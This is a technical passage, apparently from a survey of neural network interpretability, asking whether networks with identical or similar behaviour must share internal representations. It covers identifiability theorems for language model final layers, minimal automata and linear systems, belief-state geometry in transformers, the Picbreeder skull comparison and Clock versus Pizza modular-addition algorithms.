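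Braun and colleagues call a similarity matrix task-specific if the training data fully determine it. Robustness to weight noise forces a linear network to have task-specific representations, but robustness to input noise does not. They suggest that a need for robustness to weight noise may help explain why separate networks, and perhaps brains, often arrive at similar representations. Their proof shows which solution is best under weight noise, but it doesn't show that training or evolution finds that solution.

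In simulations, the weights of linear networks drifted at random while the networks continued to fit the training data. A linear decoder that could at first read the right answers from the hidden activations soon failed, although the network's own answers on those data had not changed. The correlation between two networks' similarity matrices also fluctuated unpredictably, even when the networks had the same function, unless both had minimum-norm solutions. A high or low correlation is therefore weak evidence of whether two networks compute the same function, unless one knows which kind of solution each has.

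They also drew two elephants in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, using its activations on 1,024 images of handwritten digits. This result is weaker than the linear one because only the predicted digit for each training image stayed the same, not the exact outputs. An exact version would be impossible in an identifiable network.

The researchers kept the network's function exactly the same while adding neurons that either had no effect on the output or duplicated existing neurons. These additions were enough to keep the task's structure from showing in the similarity matrix. The enlarged networks handled input noise as well as the originals did, but their accuracy fell faster under weight noise. The duplicates reduced accuracy less than the other added neurons did, because errors in the copies partly averaged out.

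### The last layer of a language model

A language model converts the text so far, x, into a final hidden vector f(x). It also has a vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two is the token's raw score, or logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ<sub>y′</sub> exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Dividing the probability of one token by that of a reference token y<sub>0</sub> removes the sum, and taking the logarithm gives

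log [p(y | x) / p(y<sub>0</sub> | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y<sub>0</sub>)).

Now suppose that a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length d, gives the same probabilities for every text. The right-hand sides must then be equal too. Choose d tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y<sub>0</sub>) are linearly independent, and make these differences the rows of a matrix L. Let L′ be the matrix for the same tokens in the second model. Then Lf(x) = L′f′(x), and therefore

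f(x) = L<sup>−1</sup>L′f′(x).

The matrix L<sup>−1</sup>L′ is the same for every text, so the final vectors of the two models differ only by a linear map. If the vectors f(x) span the whole space, the map is invertible.

For example, suppose that two models have two-dimensional vectors and the same three tokens, and that both give the tokens probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% after some text. With the third token as the reference, the two log ratios are 2 and 1. If the first model's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its final vector must be (2, 1). If the second model's are (1, 1) and (0, 2), its final vector must be (1.5, 0.5). If the two models give the same probabilities after every text, a final vector (a, b) in the first always corresponds to (a − b/2, b/2) in the second.

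Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma published this result in 2021 for a broad class of models, including image classifiers. The derivation requires that the final vectors span the space, and that the differences between token vectors do too. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues write in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that language models can easily meet this condition because they have many more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens.

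A linear map preserves any information that a linear classifier can extract from the final vector. If a linear classifier can detect whether a text is in English in one model, some linear classifier can also do so in every equivalent model. But a linear map can change every coordinate, length and angle, so the network's input-output function does not determine what a single coordinate of the vector represents.

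Knowing the architecture can narrow down which linear maps could relate the final vectors of two models with the same outputs. RMSNorm scales all of a model's final vectors to the same length, apart from a learned rescaling that the token vectors can absorb. A linear map between the final vectors of two models with RMSNorm must therefore preserve the length of every vector. If the texts produce varied enough vectors, only rotations and reflections do this, so the outputs also determine the angles between final vectors.

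The theorem does not constrain how a model computes f(x). It applies even to two models with different numbers of layers, whose hidden layers could not correspond one to one. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem. A researcher who finds a meaningful direction in a middle layer of a language model therefore cannot use this theorem to argue that every equivalent model has a counterpart to that direction.

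### Linear properties in all equivalent models or none

If the differences between token vectors all lie in a plane within a three-dimensional space, the component of the hidden activation f(x) perpendicular to that plane never affects the output probabilities. That component could encode the length of the text in one model and be zero in another model that gives the same probabilities.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) therefore drop the spanning condition and allow models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions. They prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their vectors that contribute to the dot products. These parts have the same number of dimensions in all equivalent models, so behaviour determines how many dimensions a model effectively uses, but not how many it has.

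They then ask which linear patterns equivalent models must share. For example, the text "All roads lead to Rome" might be followed by the question "What is the written language?" A model represents this question linearly if multiplying the final vector for any text by one fixed matrix and adding one fixed vector gives the final vector for that text followed by the question, at least as far as the relevant answers are concerned. A linear classifier can then predict the model's answer from the final vector for the text alone.

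Marconato and colleagues prove that if this property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities, then either all equivalent models have it or none do. In that case, the property belongs to the function, not just to one implementation of it. Someone who accepts the invariance thesis could therefore count it as part of what the network means, even though researchers discover it by examining the network's internals.

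An observer could also check from the outputs alone whether two differences between word vectors are parallel within the dimensions that matter. Researchers have often observed, for example, that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within those dimensions, this holds exactly when, after every text, the log ratio of one pair's probabilities is the same multiple of the other pair's log ratio. If the multiple is 1, then wherever "easiest" is three times as likely as "easy", "luckiest" is three times as likely as "lucky".

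But the parallels in published plots usually come from the full vectors, including any dimensions that do not affect the outputs. An equivalent model could vary so much in those dimensions that the plot would no longer show the pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may meet the spanning condition, which rules out such dimensions, or that training favours models in which the extra variation is small. Their theorem does not show which explanation is correct.

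### When the outputs are nearly equal

Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly equivalent final vectors depends on how one measures the difference.

The usual measure of the difference between two output distributions, p and p′, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p′) over outcomes drawn from p. Suppose that two classifiers both give a photograph a 99.99% probability of showing a cat. The first splits the remaining 0.01% into 0.009% for a dog and 0.001% for a truck, and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence is only 0.00018, but the logits for "dog" and "truck" each differ by 2.2 between the classifiers. If the remaining probability shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and is split in the same way, the divergence also shrinks by a factor of 1,000, but the logits still differ by 2.2.

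In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have dissimilar representations even when the KL divergence between their outputs is arbitrarily small. They started with a model in which each final vector is closer in angle to the vector of its predicted label than to any other label's vector. For a second model, they shuffled the label vectors and moved each final vector so that it kept the same angle to its own label. Then they lengthened the label vectors in both models. Both models became almost certain of the same labels, so the divergence approached zero, but their final vectors did not change, and no linear map related one model's final vectors to the other's.

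In a simulation, increasing the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of vectors perfectly, never exceeded 0.001.

Two image classifiers showed a similar rearrangement, with nearly equal losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. However, the KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, so they performed almost equally well but did not behave almost identically.

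Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that close logits do imply similar representations. They first subtract the average logit for each input, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Let D be the root-mean-square distance between the two models' logits, m the number of dimensions of the final vectors, and v the variance of one model's logits in the direction where they vary least, among the m directions that the model uses. Then the mean canonical correlation is at least

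1 − D<sup>2</sup>/(mv).

With m = 10 and v = 0.5, a distance of 1 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8, and a distance of 0.1 guarantees at least 0.998.

A small KL divergence also limits D if every probability in both models is at least some number τ, but the limit is weak. D<sup>2</sup> is then at most 4(ln τ)<sup>2</sup>/τ times the divergence. In a model with 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Even with a divergence of 0.001, the upper bound on D<sup>2</sup> would be at least 23,000.

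An observer who has a network's exact output probabilities can work out its logits up to a shared constant, but one who sees only sampled words learns little about unlikely words. A one-in-a-million word appears on average once in a million samples, and the shape of the final representation can depend on such words.

The 2026 paper applies the theory to distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, and others the squared difference in logits. The table shows averages over 25 teacher–student pairs.

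| Dataset | What the student minimised | Student's accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | Logit difference | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Logit difference | 49.3% | 0.76 |

In a third experiment, the teachers learned to represent both a bird's species and an attribute such as the colour of its crest. When students were trained on the KL divergence, a linear classifier reading the attribute from their final vectors did barely better than chance (about 3%). It did far better with students trained on logits, although these students were slightly worse at naming the species.

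The experiments support using logits for distillation, but they do not cleanly test the theorem. On the synthetic points and the bird data, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence. Their representations may have been more similar to the teacher's partly because they imitated its outputs better by either measure.

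### Symmetric outputs and symmetric layers

Sometimes a regularity in the outputs reveals a regularity in every hidden layer. A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way. For example, mirroring a photograph should mirror the outlines a network draws around the objects in it. An output that stays the same, as a classifier's label should, is a special case of equivariance.

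In the network max(0, x<sub>1</sub> − 1) + max(0, x<sub>2</sub> − 1), swapping the two inputs swaps the activations of the two hidden neurons but never changes the output. For example, the input (3, 2) gives the hidden activations 2 and 1, and (2, 3) gives 1 and 2.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that if a network's weights are identifiable, a symmetry in its input-output behaviour must also appear in every layer. Weights are identifiable if the network's function determines them up to permitted symmetries, such as reordering the neurons. Suppose that mirroring an image never changes a classifier's output. Mirroring the first layer's weights then gives a new network that treats each image as the old one treated its mirror image, so both networks compute the same function. Their weights can therefore differ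 only by a permitted symmetry, and mirroring the input to the original network changes each layer's hidden activations only by such a symmetry. If the output changes with the input, the same argument works after a matching adjustment to the last layer.

The theorem allows for spare neurons, provided that the weights come from a smaller identifiable network in a suitable way. It covers tanh networks, for which identifiability is known, but it is less certain how far it applies to ReLU networks. Even if an open set of ReLU weights is identifiable, the weights that produce symmetric functions could all lie outside it, because such functions are special. Shahverdi and colleagues also leave out skip connections, and they only conjecture that the identifiability condition holds for ordinary deep attention networks.

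They illustrated the theorem with small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for outputs that did not respect mirror symmetry. In the tanh networks, most of the 64 first-layer filters (the patterns of weights over the image) were symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with the opposite sign. Mirroring the image therefore swapped neurons or flipped their signs, as the theorem implies for exact symmetry.

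In a GELU network trained to reproduce its input image, many filters were paired with their negatives. GELU satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, just as ReLU does, so such a pair can pass a signal through the nonlinearity unchanged. The researchers fitted a linear map to predict the activations for a mirrored image from those for the original. After the first nonlinearity, the typical relative error was 0.40 for the GELU network and 0.029 for its tanh counterpart. After the next set of weights, which can combine the paired signals, the GELU network's error fell to 0.11, so its symmetry was much easier to see in the combined signals than in the neurons themselves.

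## Must all machines with the same behaviour share the same internal states?

Machines with the same behaviour can have different internal states, but they must all distinguish certain input histories. For finite automata and linear systems, the smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique, except for the names or coordinates of its states. This uniqueness is the strongest argument that behaviour fixes internal structure, but it does not determine how a machine's parts store its states. Training also often produces networks with more states than their task requires.

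### Grouping histories by what can follow

A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and moves between a finite number of states. Its output depends only on its current state. For example, an automaton might read zeros and ones and report whether it has seen an odd number of ones. The input histories 1 and 10110 are interchangeable for this task, because the correct reports will be the same after both, whatever comes next. The histories 1 and 11 are not interchangeable, because 11 has an even number of ones and so requires a different report.

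*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) formally defines two histories as equivalent if no continuation leads to different answers. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that a finite automaton can produce a behaviour exactly when this relation sorts all possible histories into finitely many groups. These groups are then the states of the smallest automaton that produces the behaviour. The parity task has two groups, so it needs two states.

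An automaton has no memory besides its state, so if two histories leave it in the same state, it must respond identically to every continuation. The two histories then belong to the same group, which means that each state the automaton can reach belongs to exactly one group. If the automaton has only one state per group, its behaviour also determines what each state outputs and which state each symbol leads to, so only the names of the states can vary.

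An automaton that counts ones modulo 4 (0, 1, 2, 3, then 0 again) can give the same parity reports by reporting "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. Its four states map onto the two states of the smaller machine. Switching it from state 0 to state 2 in the middle of a run would not change its reports. Its behaviour therefore shows that it distinguishes odd from even, but not whether it distinguishes anything else.

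Uniqueness also depends on the kind of machine. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible moves at a given step, and it accepts an input if any sequence of moves ends in an accepting state. Two such automata can have the same behaviour and the fewest states possible for it, yet differ in more than the names of their states.

### The same result for linear systems

*Extension of the Bessmertnyi Realization Theorem for Rational Functions* (2020) credits Rudolf Kalman with the corresponding theorem for linear systems, which he proved in 1963. The state of a linear system is a list of numbers x. At each step, the system replaces x with Ax + Bu and outputs Cx, where u is the input and A, B and C are fixed matrices.

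*A Balanced Truncation Primer* calls a part of the state uncontrollable if inputs have no effect on it, and unobservable if it has no effect on the output. If a system starts from zero and has neither kind of part, no smaller system has the same behaviour. If that system has state x and matrices A, B and C, any other system of the same size with the same behaviour has state Sx and matrices SAS<sup>−1</sup>, SB and CS<sup>−1</sup>, for some fixed invertible matrix S.

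Suppose a system outputs the sum of its last two inputs. One version stores those two inputs and outputs their sum. Another stores their sum and difference, and outputs the sum.

| Input | State of the first version | State of the second version | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 3) | 3 |
| 5 | (5, 3) | (8, 2) | 8 |
| 1 | (1, 5) | (6, −4) | 6 |

No linear system of this form can do the task with a single number, so behaviour determines that the state has two dimensions and, up to a change of coordinates, how it evolves. But the first number is the latest input in one version and a running sum in the other.

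### Four states in two bits

The same problem arises in automata. Suppose the machine now outputs the count modulo 4. It needs all four states, and every smallest machine with this behaviour has the same four. If the machine stores them in two bits, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the four bit patterns to the states. The table shows three of them.

| Count modulo 4 | Coding A | Coding B | Coding C |
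|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In coding A, the second bit is 1 when the count is odd. In coding B, it is 1 when the count is 1 or 2. Someone looking for a component that represents parity would find one in A and C but not in B, where the count is odd when the two bits differ. Each step of the count flips exactly one bit in B, whereas in A the steps from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 0 flip both.

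Swapping the two bits, or exchanging 0 and 1 within a bit, turns each of these three codings into eight, which accounts for all 24. These changes resemble the reordering and sign flips of tanh neurons. Even if they are treated as mere relabelling, three codings remain in which the bits track different things. A particular architecture might rule some of them out, but minimal size alone does not, just as a ReLU network can have no redundant neurons and still not be identifiable.

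### States that predict the future

A language model outputs probabilities instead of definite answers, but the same grouping works. James Crutchfield and Karl Young founded computational mechanics on this idea in 1989. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states retain everything in the past that helps to predict the future, and that they are the unique smallest set of states that does so. (The name is unfortunate, since grouping pasts by their predictions does not show what causes what. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) uses the term "predictive states" to avoid the confusion.)

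*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next, followed by 0. An observer who sees 10 cannot tell whether the next symbol is the 0 or the 1 of the cycle. Both observers give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0. For the symbol after that, the chance is 100% for the first observer and 25% for the second. The two pasts therefore belong to different causal states, although predictions of the next symbol alone would not distinguish them.

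The observer's belief state is the probability of each position in the cycle, given the symbols so far. It is (0, 0, 1) after 01 and (½, ½, 0) after 10. The three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The geometry of the belief states is the arrangement of all these points in the triangle.

Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same sequences. Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, show how to decide whether two models produce the same sequences by converting both to a canonical form. The geometry of beliefs in the smallest linear model that produces those sequences is unique up to a linear map, much as in Kalman's theorem.

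The smallest model again depends on which models one allows. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, describe a source with four symbols that a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to represent. A model whose state is a quantum bit can represent the same source, and two numbers are enough to specify an observer's beliefs about that state. An ordinary neural network can store those numbers without quantum hardware.

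### Belief states in transformers

In 2024, Shai and colleagues were the first to find this geometry in transformers. They trained a transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and whose belief states form a fractal in the triangle. A linear map from the 64 activations in the model's final layer to the belief states reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the fit became much worse.

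A second source emitted two random bits followed by a bit that was 1 if they differed. Several of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. No single layer represented the belief states well, but the layers together did. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.31). So the transformer had learned more about the future than it needed to predict the next symbol.

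These results do not show that a transformer must have this geometry to behave correctly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Rick Goldstein set its weights by hand. The theory of causal states also applies more directly to recurrent networks, which must carry everything they remember in their hidden state. A transformer can access the earlier text at every step, so it doesn't have to compress the past into a single state.

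Even a network that stores a belief can store it in different ways. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes a task in which the natural quantity to track is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to log-odds of 0, 2.2 and 4.6. Each quantity determines the other, but no linear map converts between them.

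In 2025, Riechers and colleagues extended the experiments to three kinds of recurrent network and to sources with no finite hidden Markov model. They fitted a linear map from each network's activations to the beliefs of the smallest model, then compared the angles between the mapped activations with the angles between those beliefs. In the transformers and in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, the angles matched almost perfectly (R<sup>2</sup> between 0.99 and 1.00). For the two sources with no finite hidden Markov model, a conventional approximation gave R<sup>2</sup> values between 0.36 and 0.56. Because the angles were measured after the mapping, the match shows that a linear map can recover the geometry, but not that the raw activations have the same angles.

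### One belief or several

A model can store a belief about several independent things in two ways. Suppose it gives one hidden switch a 90% chance of being on and another an 80% chance. It could store the two numbers 0.9 and 0.8, or it could store the probabilities of all four combinations: 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. Both versions support the same predictions. The first version varies in two dimensions, and the second varies in three because its four probabilities must add up to one. Adding joint probabilities gives the separate ones, but the reverse requires multiplication, so the two versions are not linearly equivalent.

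Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether training leads a transformer to store its beliefs about independent sources separately or jointly. They combined the outputs of five sources into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. Storing the beliefs separately takes 10 dimensions. The joint beliefs vary in 242 dimensions, 135 of which capture 95% of the variation. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation. Wider models, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

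The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made the beliefs about the five sources depend on one another. Storing the beliefs separately now made predictions worse, but the transformers' activations still shrank to about ten dimensions early in training. With enough noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions, and the lost accuracy was recovered. Training therefore favours separate beliefs, at least in small transformers and on artificial data. When separate and joint beliefs predict equally well, behaviour alone cannot explain this bias.

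### Belief states in ordinary text

Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, which makes the theory hard to test on real language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. The search started from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. The search produced 13 candidate groups of features. If a group encodes a belief, the position in the triangle should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five candidates passed at least one version of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

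Levinson also pushed the activations towards particular corners to see whether the text changed as expected. Only one of the five candidates scored higher on this test than all the random groups. It scored 0.42, and the highest random score was 0.36. Its corners seemed to stand for the third, first and second person, but a language model used as a judge could hardly recognise the second-person examples. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

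Ordinary text has no known hidden states, so Jerpelea (2026) added one in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, with a 5% chance at each token of moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on about 100 million tokens of this text.

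An ideal observer who knows the ring and the writing model's probabilities can identify the current direction 76% of the time. A linear readout from the new transformer identified it 58% of the time and explained about half of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.49). Much of this fit did not depend on knowledge of the ring. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.41 on the same documents.

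The ring was clearer in how the transformer arranged the eight directions. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction and looked for a plane in which the averages formed a circle. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders, but only in the model trained on the ring. The circle accounted for 38% of the variation among the averages. Jerpelea did not intervene on the activations, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the circle.

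### Why training leaves redundant states

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden neurons on the parity task. The training data contained every sequence of zeros and ones up to length 10, and the trained network answered correctly on sequences up to length 10,000. To find its states, they recorded the hidden activations after each sequence and assigned sequences with the same activations to the same state. The resulting automaton had far more than two states, but merging the equivalent ones with a standard algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

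Training can merge some of these states by itself. Suppose two histories require the same answers from then on, and the network already answers correctly after the first. Moving the second history's hidden activations closer to the first's tends to correct the answers after the second, because the output changes continuously with the activations. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs of histories that merged required the same answers after every continuation.

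But many equivalent pairs did not merge. Van Rossem and Saxe's theory predicts that merging requires small initial weights, enough data and sufficiently long histories. The members of some pairs may also never come close enough during training to affect each other. The network can answer correctly on sequences of any length once enough pairs have merged to make the number of states finite. The training error depends only on the outputs, so it doesn't penalise the redundant states that remain.

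*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) describes extracting automata from recurrent networks and then minimising them. This reliably produced the smallest correct machine for every test language except one, where it succeeded in three runs out of five. The smallest machine can therefore summarise a network's behaviour well even when the network has many more states.

Finite training data do not determine even that summary. A machine could report the correct parity for sequences up to length 10 and "even" for all longer ones. It would fit van Rossem and Saxe's training data perfectly, but the smallest automaton with its behaviour has 21 states instead of two, because it must keep track of length as well as parity. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem to test for such differences. It checks whether a trained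 model allows the same continuations after sequences that lead to the same true state, and different continuations after sequences that lead to different states.

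## Do trained networks that behave alike also work alike inside?

Trained networks can behave almost identically and still have very different hidden neurons. How much the neurons differ depends partly on what "behave alike" means. Two networks may be functionally equivalent, they may do equally well at a task with different raw outputs, or they may only have learned from similar data. In the second case, for example, two classifiers may both label a photo of a cat correctly, although one gives "cat" a probability of 99% and the other 51%. Only functional equivalence bears directly on the invariance thesis.

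### One skull, two networks

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures by picking one or more of 15 images as parents of the next generation. Each image came from its own small neural network, which took a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returned a colour. The image therefore shows the network's output for every pixel. A hidden neuron can be displayed in the same way, by colouring each pixel according to the neuron's activation there.

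*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw a skull. People bred the first on Picbreeder, and the researchers trained the second by gradient descent to copy its picture. The bred network had irregular wiring, because the breeding algorithm could add neurons and connections as well as change weights. Its neurons used a mixture of activation functions, such as sine, tanh and the Gaussian. Gradient descent failed to reproduce the picture on this wiring. The researchers rewrote the bred network as a layered network that performs the same computation, adding neurons that pass a number on unchanged where a connection had skipped layers. They then gave this layered architecture new random weights and trained it to return the bred network's colour at each pixel. The two layered networks have the same architecture, and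 their skulls look the same.

The hidden neurons of the two networks differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Different neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network has only 24 distinct neuron images. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches of fine detail, and Kumar and colleagues found no sign of left-right symmetry in any of the 12 layers before the output.

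They also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that had no obvious meaning. The researchers tried to choose printed examples that showed both networks at their best, and also published the full set.

Two small networks show how this can happen even when the functions are exactly equal:

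max(0, 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x))  and  max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

Both networks output a triangular peak of height 1 between x = −1 and x = 1. The first network computes the distance from zero and uses it for both sides of the peak. Raising its bias from 1 to 1.2 makes the peak taller and widens both sides equally. Doubling the weight on max(0, x) narrows only the right side, an orderly asymmetry like the wink. In the second network, changing any single weight makes the peak lopsided. If the outgoing weight of the first neuron rises from 1 to 1.2, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at x = −0.5 but from 0.5 to 0.8 at x = 0.5, and it no longer returns to zero on the right.

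### What the skulls show

Kumar and colleagues say the trained skull network has a "fractured entangled representation". They call it fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single thing, such as the shape shared by the two halves of the face, and entangled because features that should be independent interfere with one another. They hypothesise that ordinary gradient descent towards a fixed target tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large language models too, and that these harm generalisation, creativity and further learning.

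The skull networks are better evidence for the claim about further learning than for the claim about generalisation. The two networks respond differently to changes in their weights, which could affect what they learn next. But generalisation depends only on the function a network computes, and both networks draw the same skull. Testing generalisation would require a network trained on only part of the picture, and the trained network learned from all of it.

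The evidence about language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but was wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the procedures had merged or the later model had enough separate ones to cover more cases.

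The comparison has other limits. The networks are tiny, each draws a single image, and the paper examines only three images in depth. The two skulls look the same, but that doesn't show that the networks compute exactly the same function. The choice of pictures may also favour the bred networks, since every target was an image that one of them had already drawn compactly.

Some of the disorder could also come from the choice of coordinates. If a layer contains several neurons that pass numbers on unchanged, they can be mixed without affecting the output, as in a linear network. Kumar and colleagues therefore also plotted principal components, the mixtures of neurons that account for most of the variation, and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered. This is consistent with the theorem that a symmetric output requires symmetric layers, because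 the skull is only roughly symmetric and these networks need not be identifiable.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the order in which the features arose. The bred skull's ancestors first became symmetrical, then looked like a face, and only later like a skull, whereas gradient descent was aimed at the finished picture from the start. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of breeding algorithm to reproduce a fixed target image, with no people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than the choice between breeding and gradient descent.

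### Training for regular neurons

In *Are UFOs Real?*, a follow-up from November 2026, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues kept the fixed target and gradient descent but added a penalty for irregular neurons. They trained a second network alongside the one that draws the picture. The second network had to compress each hidden neuron's image into two numbers and rebuild the image from them, given the neuron's layer and activation function. The error in the rebuilt images counted towards the first network's loss, so neurons with simple, regular images added less to it. The researchers rescaled every image to the same mean and variance beforehand so that the first network could not lower the error by shrinking its activations.

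They tested this on a butterfly image from Picbreeder. Ordinary training again produced irregular neurons, while training with the penalty produced neurons that were more often symmetric and showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. The penalty did not work from every random starting point, and the more regular networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Many of their neurons were also redundant, though ideally a network would represent each feature only once. Still, the result shows that disordered neurons are not an inevitable result of the picture, the architecture or gradient descent.

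Sheppard and colleagues then looked for a practical benefit. They trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97, where x/y is the number z for which y·z and x leave the same remainder when divided by 97. In such experiments, a network often answers all the training problems correctly long before it can solve the others, a delay known as grokking. The median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half with weight decay alone, and 8,000 with the best version of the penalty, which acted on attention weights instead of neurons.

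This is evidence that pressure towards regular internals can speed up learning, but it does not compare networks that already behave alike. Some of the benefit also did not depend on what the second network had learned. In a related set-up, a second network with fixed random weights reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000, perhaps because it still forced the attention weights through a narrow bottleneck.

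### Adding on a clock

Networks that perform a task equally well can still have different raw outputs, so they can differ more inside than networks whose outputs match exactly. The best-studied example is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 12, this is clock arithmetic, so 10 + 5 = 3.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. They found two main algorithms among the networks that answered every question correctly. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 5 at 150°.

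The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 450°, which is 90° past a full turn, or 3 o'clock. To do this, a network must multiply the two points' coordinates, not just add them, because cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Attention can do the multiplication.

The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two points. If the circle has radius 1, the midpoint of 10 and 5 lies 0.26 from the centre, in the direction of 225°. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies 0.97 from the centre, in the direction of 45°. These midpoints, like those of all other pairs whose sum is 3, lie on one line through the centre. Doubling either direction gives the position of 3, since 2 × 45° = 90° and 2 × 225° = 450°, which is the same direction as 90°. Each possible sum has its own line, and the regions closest to each line divide the disc into slices like those of a pizza.

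A network can approximately double an angle without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t for any angle t. Two ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, because |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't show whether the sum is 8 or 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of near-opposites are still close to the centre. Trained networks deal with this by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%.

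On a single circle with modulus 12, the Clock algorithm gives a candidate answer c the score cos(30° × (a + b − c)). The Pizza algorithm multiplies this by |cos(15° × (a − b))|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre.

| Numbers | Sum modulo 12 | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
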